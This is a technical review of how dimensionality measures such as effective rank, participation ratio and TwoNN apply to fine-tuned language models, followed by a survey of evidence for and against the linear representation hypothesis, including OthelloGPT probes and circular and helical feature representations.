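# Does Narrow Fine-Tuning Compress a Model's Internal Representations? Evidence and Its Relation to the Linear Representation Hypothesis

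## Counting the directions a representation uses

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, usually containing several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector is the model's activation, or hidden state, at that layer and position. The activations at one layer for a given set of texts form a cloud of points, which is the model's representation of those texts at that layer.

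Further training on a single task can reduce the number of directions a model's activations occupy. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation, to forecast time series. They estimated the number of directions using a measure called effective rank. On time-series inputs, the average effective rank across layers fell from about 50 to about 27. On Wikipedia passages, it fell from about 165 to about 25, while the model became worse at predicting text.

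Results of this kind suggest the general claim that narrow fine-tuning compresses a model's internal representations. Testing this claim requires a definition of "the number of directions in use". Researchers use several definitions, and the counts they give for the same set of points can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Pretraining and the kinds of fine-tuning

Developers commonly pretrain a model on general-purpose tasks, for which data are plentiful, then fine-tune it on the target task, for which data may be scarce (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*). Pretraining a language model mostly means training it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text.

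Fine-tuning covers several procedures, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) work with more than one of them in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*.

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer supplies pairs of an instruction and a response, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the response.
- **Preference-based fine-tuning.** In direct preference optimization (DPO), the data consist of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ compares the probability of a response under the model with its probability under a fixed reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the comparison.
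- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** The model writes its own answers, a program checks them (for instance by running unit tests on code), and training raises the expected reward.

Whichever of these methods is used, the data determines whether fine-tuning is narrow. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, produces a general assistant when the data is a broad mixture of instructions and a specialised model when it is one kind of document. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), some models learned from synthetic documents that repeat false facts about baking cakes, others from risky financial advice, and others from a guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word.

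### Principal components and their shares of the variance

Suppose that a researcher has collected $N$ activations $h_1,\dots,h_N$, each with $d$ coordinates, from one layer. With $\bar h$ for their mean, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_n-\bar h)(h_n-\bar h)^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the principal components, which are mutually perpendicular directions ordered by the variance along them. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ is its share of the total. The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

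*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), a study of neurons in rats, illustrates the spectrum with three simulated neurons. Their joint activity could fill a three-dimensional space, but the points lie mostly on a plane, so two components hold almost all of the variance and the third holds the rest. The rank of the covariance matrix is still three, because rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue, however small. This makes rank of little use on real activations, where a trace of noise makes every eigenvalue nonzero. The measures below all give less weight to the small eigenvalues.

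The most direct remedy is to count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance:

$$k_{90}=\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ge 0.9\Big\}.$$

*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) defines linear dimension using this 90% threshold, but the threshold is a convention. *SliceFine* (2025) applies an 85% threshold to its curves, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports the number of components needed to reach 98%.

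The participation ratio needs no threshold, which is the reason that *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives for preferring it. It came into the study of neural networks from physics, where it measures how localised a wave or a collective motion is:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If $D$ components share the variance equally and the rest have none, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls it a soft count, because adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

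Effective rank is also a soft count, based on entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The participation ratio equals 1 when one direction holds all the variance and $d$ when all directions hold the same amount. *InTrain* (2026) notes that the participation ratio is related to the Rényi entropy of order 2, a variant of entropy that gives more weight to the most probable outcomes. Specifically, the participation ratio is the exponential of that entropy, while effective rank is the exponential of Shannon entropy, which is the Rényi entropy of order 1. Rényi entropy never increases as its order increases, so the participation ratio of a spectrum is never larger than its effective rank, and the effective rank is never larger than the rank.

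### One spectrum, three answers

The following spectrum shows how far apart the measures can be. One component holds half of the variance, and 500 others hold 0.1% each.

The squared shares sum to $0.5^2+500\times0.001^2=0.2505$, so the participation ratio, which is the inverse of this sum, is about 4. The large component contributes $-0.5\ln0.5\approx0.35$ to the entropy, and the 500 small ones together contribute $-0.5\ln0.001\approx3.45$. The total is 3.80, so the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy, is about 45. Reaching 90% of the variance requires 401 components, the large one and 400 of the small ones.

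All three numbers are correct, but they weight the 500 small shares differently. Squaring nearly removes these shares from the participation ratio, while the entropy retains much of their weight. The threshold count counts each small component as one full dimension until it reaches the threshold, and it also depends on the threshold chosen (351 components at 85%, 481 at 98%). Chun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that if you take as many leading components as the participation ratio, they typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance. In this spectrum the first four components explain just over 50%, so the rule of thumb depends on a smoother decline than this one.

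Effective rank, which many papers call RankMe, is computed in two ways. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed the measure as a way to judge image models without labelled data. Its formula has the same form as the one above, but $p_i$ is each singular value's share of the sum of the activation matrix's singular values, rather than a share of variance. For centred activations, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so this version never gives a smaller number, and in the example it gives about 457 instead of 45. Roger and colleagues and Li and colleagues use shares of variance, whereas *When, Not How Much* (2026), an evaluation of forecasting models, uses singular values. Effective ranks from different papers therefore cannot be compared until the convention each one uses is known. Garrido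 and colleagues restrict RankMe further, to comparisons between different runs of the same training method.

Some authors describe the decay of the spectrum and do not count components at all. If the eigenvalues follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha},$$

a larger exponent $\alpha$ means that the variance falls off faster and that fewer directions carry most of it. Li and colleagues report this exponent (under the name αReQ) next to effective rank and point out that it does not change with the width of the model. To translate it into counts, take 1,000 components. With $\alpha=1$, 473 of them are needed for 90% of the variance and the participation ratio is about 34. With $\alpha=2$, six are enough and the participation ratio is 2.5. The exponent is only meaningful where a power law fits, and the spectrum with one large component and 500 equal ones is a case where it does not.

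Every measure so far depends only on the shares $p_i$, and halving all activations or rotating the whole cloud of activations does not change them. So a model could move its activations into entirely new directions during fine-tuning and keep the same participation ratio.

### Curved clouds and intrinsic dimension

Principal components are straight lines, but a cloud of activations can be curved. For example, a single number, the angle, locates any point on a circle, so the circle has dimension 1 in the sense of free coordinates. If points are spread uniformly at random around the circle, however, their variance splits equally between two perpendicular directions. The participation ratio and effective rank are therefore both 2, and capturing 90% of the variance requires both components.

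The gap can be much wider. The value of $t$ alone still locates any point on the curve $(\cos t,\sin t,\cos 2t,\sin 2t,\dots,\cos kt,\sin kt)$, yet the curve's variance spreads evenly over $2k$ directions. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) describes intrinsic dimension as a nonlinear analogue of principal component analysis, which finds one global linear rank, whereas intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of degrees of freedom that describe the data locally.

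The most common estimator in this literature is TwoNN, introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). For each point, it measures the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes their ratio, $\mu=r_2/r_1$. This ratio depends on the dimension because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. On a line, the second neighbour is often twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, a small increase in radius adds so much volume that the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first.

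The derivation is short. In $m$ dimensions, the ball that reaches to the first neighbour has a volume proportional to $r_1^m$, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has a volume proportional to $r_2^m-r_1^m$. If the density of points is roughly constant over this small region, the two volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Their ratio is $\mu^m-1$, and the unknown density cancels out of its distribution. It follows that

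$$P(\mu\le x)=F(x)=1-x^{-m},\qquad m=-\frac{\ln\big(1-F(\mu)\big)}{\ln\mu}.$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/m}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. To estimate the dimension, one computes $\mu$ for every point, sorts the values to estimate $F$, plots $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln\mu$ and fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate. Facco and colleagues discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can change the slope. For a heavy-tailed dataset of true dimension 20, the estimate was 6.05 with those points and 22.16 without them. The method gave 2.01 on 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space.

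TwoNN can overestimate or underestimate dimension. Facco and colleagues obtained overestimates for cubes with sharp edges, while Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. TwoNN also counts noisy directions when points lie so close together that the distances between neighbours reflect mostly noise. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, developed an extension that uses ratios of distances to other neighbours and is more robust to noise. A comparison between two models with the same estimator and settings is likely to be more reliable than either absolute value.

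Intrinsic dimension can be larger than the participation ratio, and it is not always the better measure. A Gaussian cloud with the spectrum from the worked example has a participation ratio of 4, but at close range it extends in all 501 directions, and with enough samples its intrinsic dimension is 501. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), where theory predicted the dimension in advance, the 95% variance threshold and the participation ratio matched the prediction better than the nearest-neighbour methods did. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) found that intrinsic dimension inside language models reflected the meaning of the inputs, while linear dimension reflected more superficial properties of their composition. A fall in one kind of dimension is therefore weak evidence that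 the other has fallen.

### Four things that can be low-dimensional

Papers on fine-tuning call at least four different things "low-dimensional": the spread of the activations (which the measures above describe), the change in activations, the change in weights, and the set of features that the model encodes.

The activation difference compares the two models on the same input. If $h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$ is the original model's activation at layer $\ell$ and position $j$, and $h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j}$ is that of the fine-tuned model, the difference is

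$$\delta_{\ell,j}=h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}.$$

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages these differences over 10,000 unrelated texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, and finds that the averages reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. This result does not show whether the representations were compressed. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, all the differences would lie along a single direction, but the spectrum of the activations would not change, because the covariance matrix subtracts the mean. Conversely, if fine-tuning halved the activations along the 500 small components of the worked example, the differences would spread evenly over 500 directions, but the participation ratio of the activations would fall from 4 to about 1.6.

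The weight update is the difference $\Delta W=W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}}$ between the weights after and before fine-tuning. It is a matrix of parameters and does not depend on the input. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique, forces this matrix to have a low rank, and Roger and colleagues used ranks of 4 and 8 in some of their runs. A low-rank update can leave the activations about as spread out as before, or it can concentrate them sharply. For example, if a layer's output varies equally along 1,000 directions, a rank-one update can amplify one direction until its variance is 1,000 times larger. The participation ratio then drops from 1,000 to about 4, although the other 999 directions carry as much variance as before.

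The same term can refer to different quantities, which adds to the confusion. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes one participation ratio for hidden activations and another for weight matrices. *Less is More* (2025), a study of local dimension in language models, distinguishes its own use of "intrinsic dimension" from that of Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), for whom the term concerns the space of a model's parameters and how far training can be restricted within that space.

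Features are properties of the input that a model encodes, such as the sentiment of a sentence. According to the linear representation hypothesis, discussed in the next section, models encode them as directions. The number of features has no fixed relation to the number of principal components, because a space can hold more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions (researchers call this superposition). Roger and colleagues, for example, analysed their models with a crosscoder, which rewrites the activations of two models as combinations of a few entries from a shared dictionary. The dictionary had 4,096 entries for activations with 1,024 coordinates. That size was a design choice, not a count of the model's features, but it allowed for more features than the layer has coordinates.

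### A claim that a measurement could refute

"Fine-tuning compresses representations" becomes testable once it names a model, a layer, a set of inputs and a measure. Let $m(M,\ell,X)$ be the value of measure $m$ for model $M$ at layer $\ell$ on inputs $X$. The claim is then

$$m(M^{\text{ft}},\ell,X)<m(M^{\text{base}},\ell,X),$$

with the same inputs and the same number of samples on both sides, since finite samples bias several of these measures.

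A claim about compression has to include the measure used, because one measure can fall while another rises. If a model starts with the spectrum of the worked example and ends with ten equal components, its effective rank falls from 45 to 10 and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance falls from 401 to 9, but its participation ratio rises from 4 to 10.

The choice of layer also affects the result. In Roger and colleagues' forecasting model, the drop in effective rank on time-series inputs was an average over all 28 layers. Effective rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones, roughly layers 8 to 17. A measurement must also specify which token positions it uses. Roger and colleagues used every position except the first, where an artefact of the attention mechanism distorts the measurement, while Li and colleagues used only the last token of each sequence.

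*Less is More* fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older and smaller language model, on human dialogues and measured the effect on several kinds of text. It sampled 60,000 tokens from 7,000 text sequences at the final hidden layer, applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token and averaged the results. The mean dimension fell on held-out dialogues of the same kind and hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit. In the forecasting model, by contrast, the larger fall was on Wikipedia text, which was not used in the fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in model, task, layers and measure, so they do not contradict each other, but neither supports a claim about narrow fine-tuning that does not specify the inputs.

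## The linear representation hypothesis and the evidence for and against it

The measures in the previous section describe how a model's activations spread out, but not what the model encodes in them. The best-known account of how models encode features of their input is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that they do so as directions in activation space. If so, the directions a model gains or loses in fine-tuning could correspond to features it gains or loses. Whether they do depends on which version of the hypothesis is true, and for which features.

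### From word vectors to a general hypothesis

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, credit the hypothesis to Mikolov and colleagues (2013), who studied the word vectors of recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. Differences between these vectors showed a regularity:

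$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{king})-\mathrm{emb}(\text{queen})\approx\mathrm{emb}(\text{man})-\mathrm{emb}(\text{woman}).$$

If this holds across the vocabulary, adding one fixed vector to any male word gives its female counterpart, and that vector is a direction for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that how often such analogies worked depended on the test. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark, BATS.

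Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) proposed a version of the hypothesis in which a concept can have more than one direction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) states their linear subspace hypothesis as the claim that all of a model's information about a concept, such as verbal number (singular or plural), lies in a linear subspace. That subspace can be a line, a plane or a space of higher dimension.

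The current wording of the hypothesis, that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space, comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022). The survey by Lee and colleagues found that only five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, some of them in psychology, and that 612 had used it by December 2025.

This wording covers several claims. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two of them. One is that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line. The other is that an activation is a sum of features, few of which are active at once:

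$$h(t)=\sum_i f_i(t)\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(t)$ is its strength on input $t$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, which is a sum of this kind, from linear accessibility, which means that a linear function of the activation recovers $f_i$. The two can come apart. When directions overlap, as they do in superposition, the dot product of the activation with $v_1$ also picks up a little of every other active feature. A non-linear decoder may be able to remove this interference where a linear one cannot.

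The hypothesis also varies in scope. Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. A single counter-example refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) considers a demanding form of the strong version, in which the directions must also be universal and disentangled, and judges it "almost certainly false" for transformers. It also finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features.

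### The formal account of Park, Choe and Veitch

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) gave the hypothesis a mathematical form. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and state three claims, which the survey by Lee and colleagues labels as follows:

- Subspace: the differences between the words in all such pairs belong to a shared subspace, which for a two-valued concept is a single direction.
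- Measurement: a linear probe on the activation can read the value of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output.

At the last layer, the three claims are closely connected. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the model's final activation for the text $x$, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the output vector of the token $y$. The model turns the dot products $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. It follows that

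$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The subspace claim is about the difference vector in brackets. This vector also works as a linear probe, since its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". An intervention that adds a vector $u$ to $\lambda(x)$ changes these log-odds by $u^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$. To change gender without affecting the choice between English and French, $u$ must have a zero dot product with the difference vectors for language.

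A model's outputs do not determine the angles between its vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can replace $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$. Every dot product between the two stays the same, and therefore so does every probability, but lengths and angles can change. Park and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with a causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a choice of $A$ that places texts and tokens in one shared space. In that space, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular, and the same vector can be used both to measure a concept and to steer it.

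In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation, plurality and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and a whole. Their finding that independent concepts are perpendicular now carries less weight, because Golechha and Nandi showed in 2024 that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

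The freedom to choose $A$ also matters for compression. Multiplying all activations by a matrix can change their variance spectrum, and therefore their effective rank and participation ratio, while a suitably adjusted linear probe still gives the same readings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different definition of when two representations are the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises a 2024 theorem about models that assign the same probabilities to all outputs. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all of these models or in none.

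### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Researchers test the hypothesis on trained models mainly in three ways. They train linear probes to predict a feature from the activations. They steer the model by adding a direction to its activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. They also train sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuild each activation from only a few of those directions. The table lists selected results from the survey by Lee and colleagues.

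| Feature | Model | Layers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude of places, release dates of books | Llama 2, Pythia | accuracy levels off about halfway through | probes |
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B | strongest in the middle | probes, steering |
| Liberal or conservative perspective | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | strongest in the middle | probes, steering |
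| Refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three others | Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 13B | strongest at layer 15 in a 28-layer model | probes, steering |
| Shift to positive sentiment, less toxic text | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 3 8B | strongest in the middle | steering |
| Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, deception | Claude 3 Sonnet | intermediate | sparse autoencoder, steering |

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in linear form, but not that the model uses it, and simple cues in the input can account for part of the probe's accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four influential probing studies, on geography, Othello, truth and user demographics, by comparing each probe with predictions from the input text alone. Some of the original claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

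Steering is better evidence that a model uses a direction. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began writing about the bridge. Sparse autoencoders on their own are weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because they can only describe activations as sums of directions. They do find directions with recognisable meanings, such as one for words beginning with "w" in Pythia-70M, a very small model. But they would split a feature with a different geometry into separate directions, and researchers would have to examine these together to recognise the feature.

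Finding that a model represents one feature linearly is also weak evidence that it represents similar features linearly. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear map could take a model's activation for a subject, such as a country, to its activation for a related object, such as the capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data but failed for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive.

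Explanations for why models represent features linearly remain tentative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points to the network's many affine operations (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which can manipulate directions with little distortion. It adds that the network repeatedly rescales its activations, which may favour encoding information in their direction rather than their length. Nanda and colleagues suggest that matrix multiplication makes it easy for each neuron to extract its own subset of linear features.

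### Othello

One instructive case is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips every line of opposing discs that it encloses. The model has eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation. It was trained on 20 million games, each given only as a list of moves chosen at random from the legal ones, and it never received a description of the board or the rules.

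*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original paper on the model, tested whether probes could recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Non-linear probes could, but linear probes performed poorly. This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with different labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The results, by layer, were:

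| Probe | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

For comparison, always choosing the most common state of each square at each move gives 61.8%.

The labels make such a difference because the players alternate. Let $c$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Then $cs$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. A linear probe can add $c$ and $s$ but cannot multiply them, so it cannot compute the absolute colour even from exact values of both. It can still detect empty squares. Over a full game, slightly less than half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%, close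 to the 75% that the black-and-white probes reached.

Nanda and colleagues then checked whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the model's representation of one square by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on a board with that change. When they flipped a disc's colour, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it, about the same as with an earlier, more complicated non-linear method (0.12). When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

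Late in the game, the model often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the complete board, so it probably has other ways of finding them besides its representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds even in an Othello model with one layer, so board directions do not require a deep network.

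The example supports the hypothesis, because researchers looked for a linear feature and found one that the model uses. It also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since a feature that seemed non-linear became linear once they defined it differently.

OthelloGPT also bears on compression because its training task is extremely narrow. A probe that classifies a square into three states computes three scores, but only the differences between them affect its answer, so it needs two independent directions. The four centre squares are never empty and need only one direction each, so the 64 squares need at most 124 directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether two directions per square are enough. Removing a square's two directions from the activations at the end of layer 5 reduced the accuracy of a newly trained probe from 99.4% to 33%, which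 is chance level for three states.

The directions for different squares share some structure. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) projected them onto two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares have neighbouring directions, which together reproduce the grid of the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that uses this structure. It describes each square with 52 numbers and each state with two, and multiplies the two descriptions to recover the board. The probe was almost perfectly accurate while reading only $52\times2=104$ dimensions of the activation.

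So a model that learned only the legal moves in one game uses about a hundred of its 512 dimensions to represent the board. A narrow task can still require many directions if the model has to keep track of many things at once. The comparison with fine-tuning is limited because OthelloGPT learned its task from scratch and had no broader representation to lose. The number of directions a probe needs also does not show how much variance lies along each of them.

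### Circles, helices and concentric codes

Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days and months in general-purpose language models. A circle can place every day of the week next to both of its neighbours, which a straight line cannot do because it has two ends. The researchers grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by similarity and examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

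Two directions can always hold two separate features, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for a truly two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog could be parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because the position along one axis restricts the position along the other. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of directions on a combined score for irreducibility.

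To test whether models compute with the circles, the researchers posed questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B 29. The corresponding figures for months were 125 and 143 of 144. The researchers fitted a probe that maps the activation for day number $\alpha$ to the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big),$$

then moved the activation to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. A circle in the activations is therefore not enough to show that a model can calculate with it.

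Later work casts doubt on whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, as expected if position on the circle represents time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation part of the way towards the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. When they moved it around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged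 in a circle. The arrangement is still two-dimensional, but these results weaken part of the evidence that it represents a continuous quantity.

Numbers provide a related case. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found spiral representations, or helices, of the numbers in two-digit addition problems in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. In its simplest form, a helix with period $T$ places the number $n$ at

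$$\big(n,\ \cos(2\pi n/T),\ \sin(2\pi n/T)\big).$$

With $T=10$, for instance, numbers that end in the same digit have the same last two coordinates. A linear probe can recover a number's size from the first coordinate, so the helix combines a linear feature with a circular one.

Circles and helices refute the strong version of the hypothesis if a "direction" has to be a single line. They leave the weak version untouched. They also leave the linear subspace hypothesis untouched, because a circle lies in a plane and this helix in a three-dimensional space. Engels and colleagues accept this reply. They regard their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. They revise the sum from the start of this section accordingly:

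$$h(t)=\sum_i V_i\,f_i(t),$$

where $f_i(t)$ is now a short vector and $V_i$ is a matrix whose columns span the subspace of the feature. The condition that each feature be low-dimensional and irreducible is essential, since any set of activations at all fits into a subspace if that subspace can be as large as the whole space. In practice, the boundary is not sharp. Engels and colleagues had to replace their strict definition with a matter of degree, and they did not find many other interpretable features of this kind.

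Concentric codes, which represent a feature by its distance from a centre, are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found them in gated recurrent units (GRUs), small recurrent networks that store the position of a token in a sequence. A linear function that increases on one side of the centre decreases on the opposite side, so no linear probe, however many dimensions it uses, can read this distance from points all around the centre. This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis even in its multidimensional form. However, GRUs have a different architecture from current language models, and not all GRUs behave this way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained GRUs and two other types of recurrent network to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' hidden states with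 a linear code that combines each number with its position, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time on average.

Zhang and McCoy raise a different objection to the hypothesis, about how features combine. If an activation is the sum of the directions for 2, 1 and 7, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same activation. A separate direction for each number in each position would avoid this, but natural language would need an enormous number of directions. Their alternative is tensor product representations, which multiply a vector for each item by a vector for its position and add up the products. The 104-dimensional probe for OthelloGPT combines squares and states in the same way. Linear probes also work on such representations, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg recovered the original linear probes for Othello from the parameters of their own probe. The separate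 directions that probes find may therefore reflect a more structured representation.

### Claims that specify a model, a layer, a feature and data

By September 2026, the survey by Lee and colleagues could list confirmations and counter-examples side by side. It argues that the general question of whether the hypothesis is true has no answer. A claim becomes testable only when it specifies a model $M$, a location $l$ within it, a feature $f$ and a distribution of evaluation data $D$. The claim that the model represents the feature linearly then means that some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

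$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h^{(l)}_M(x)+b,\ f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the researcher states in advance. The claim that the model uses the feature is separate and requires an intervention. Othello illustrates the definition. With the share of misclassified squares as the loss and a tolerance of 2%, the claim is true at layer 4 for "mine", "yours" and "empty" and false for "black", "white" and "empty", although the model, the layer and the games are the same.

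Many papers do not meet this standard. The survey finds that a large share of the literature cites the hypothesis to justify linear methods, often based on results about other layers or features. Fine-tuning produces a new $M$, in which a feature that was linear in the original model may no longer be linear, so researchers have to test the feature again.

The mathematical results do not fill this gap, because they apply only to the last layer. The derivation by Park, Choe and Veitch relies on the model multiplying its final activation directly by the output vectors. An activation in an earlier layer first passes through further non-linear layers, so the equation for the log-odds no longer holds. The same restriction applies to Jiang and colleagues (2024), who showed that training with softmax and the usual loss function promotes linear structure. In any layer, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation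 raises its dot product with $v$ by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$, so a steering vector always moves the reading of a probe that uses the same direction, but this does not determine how the later layers respond.

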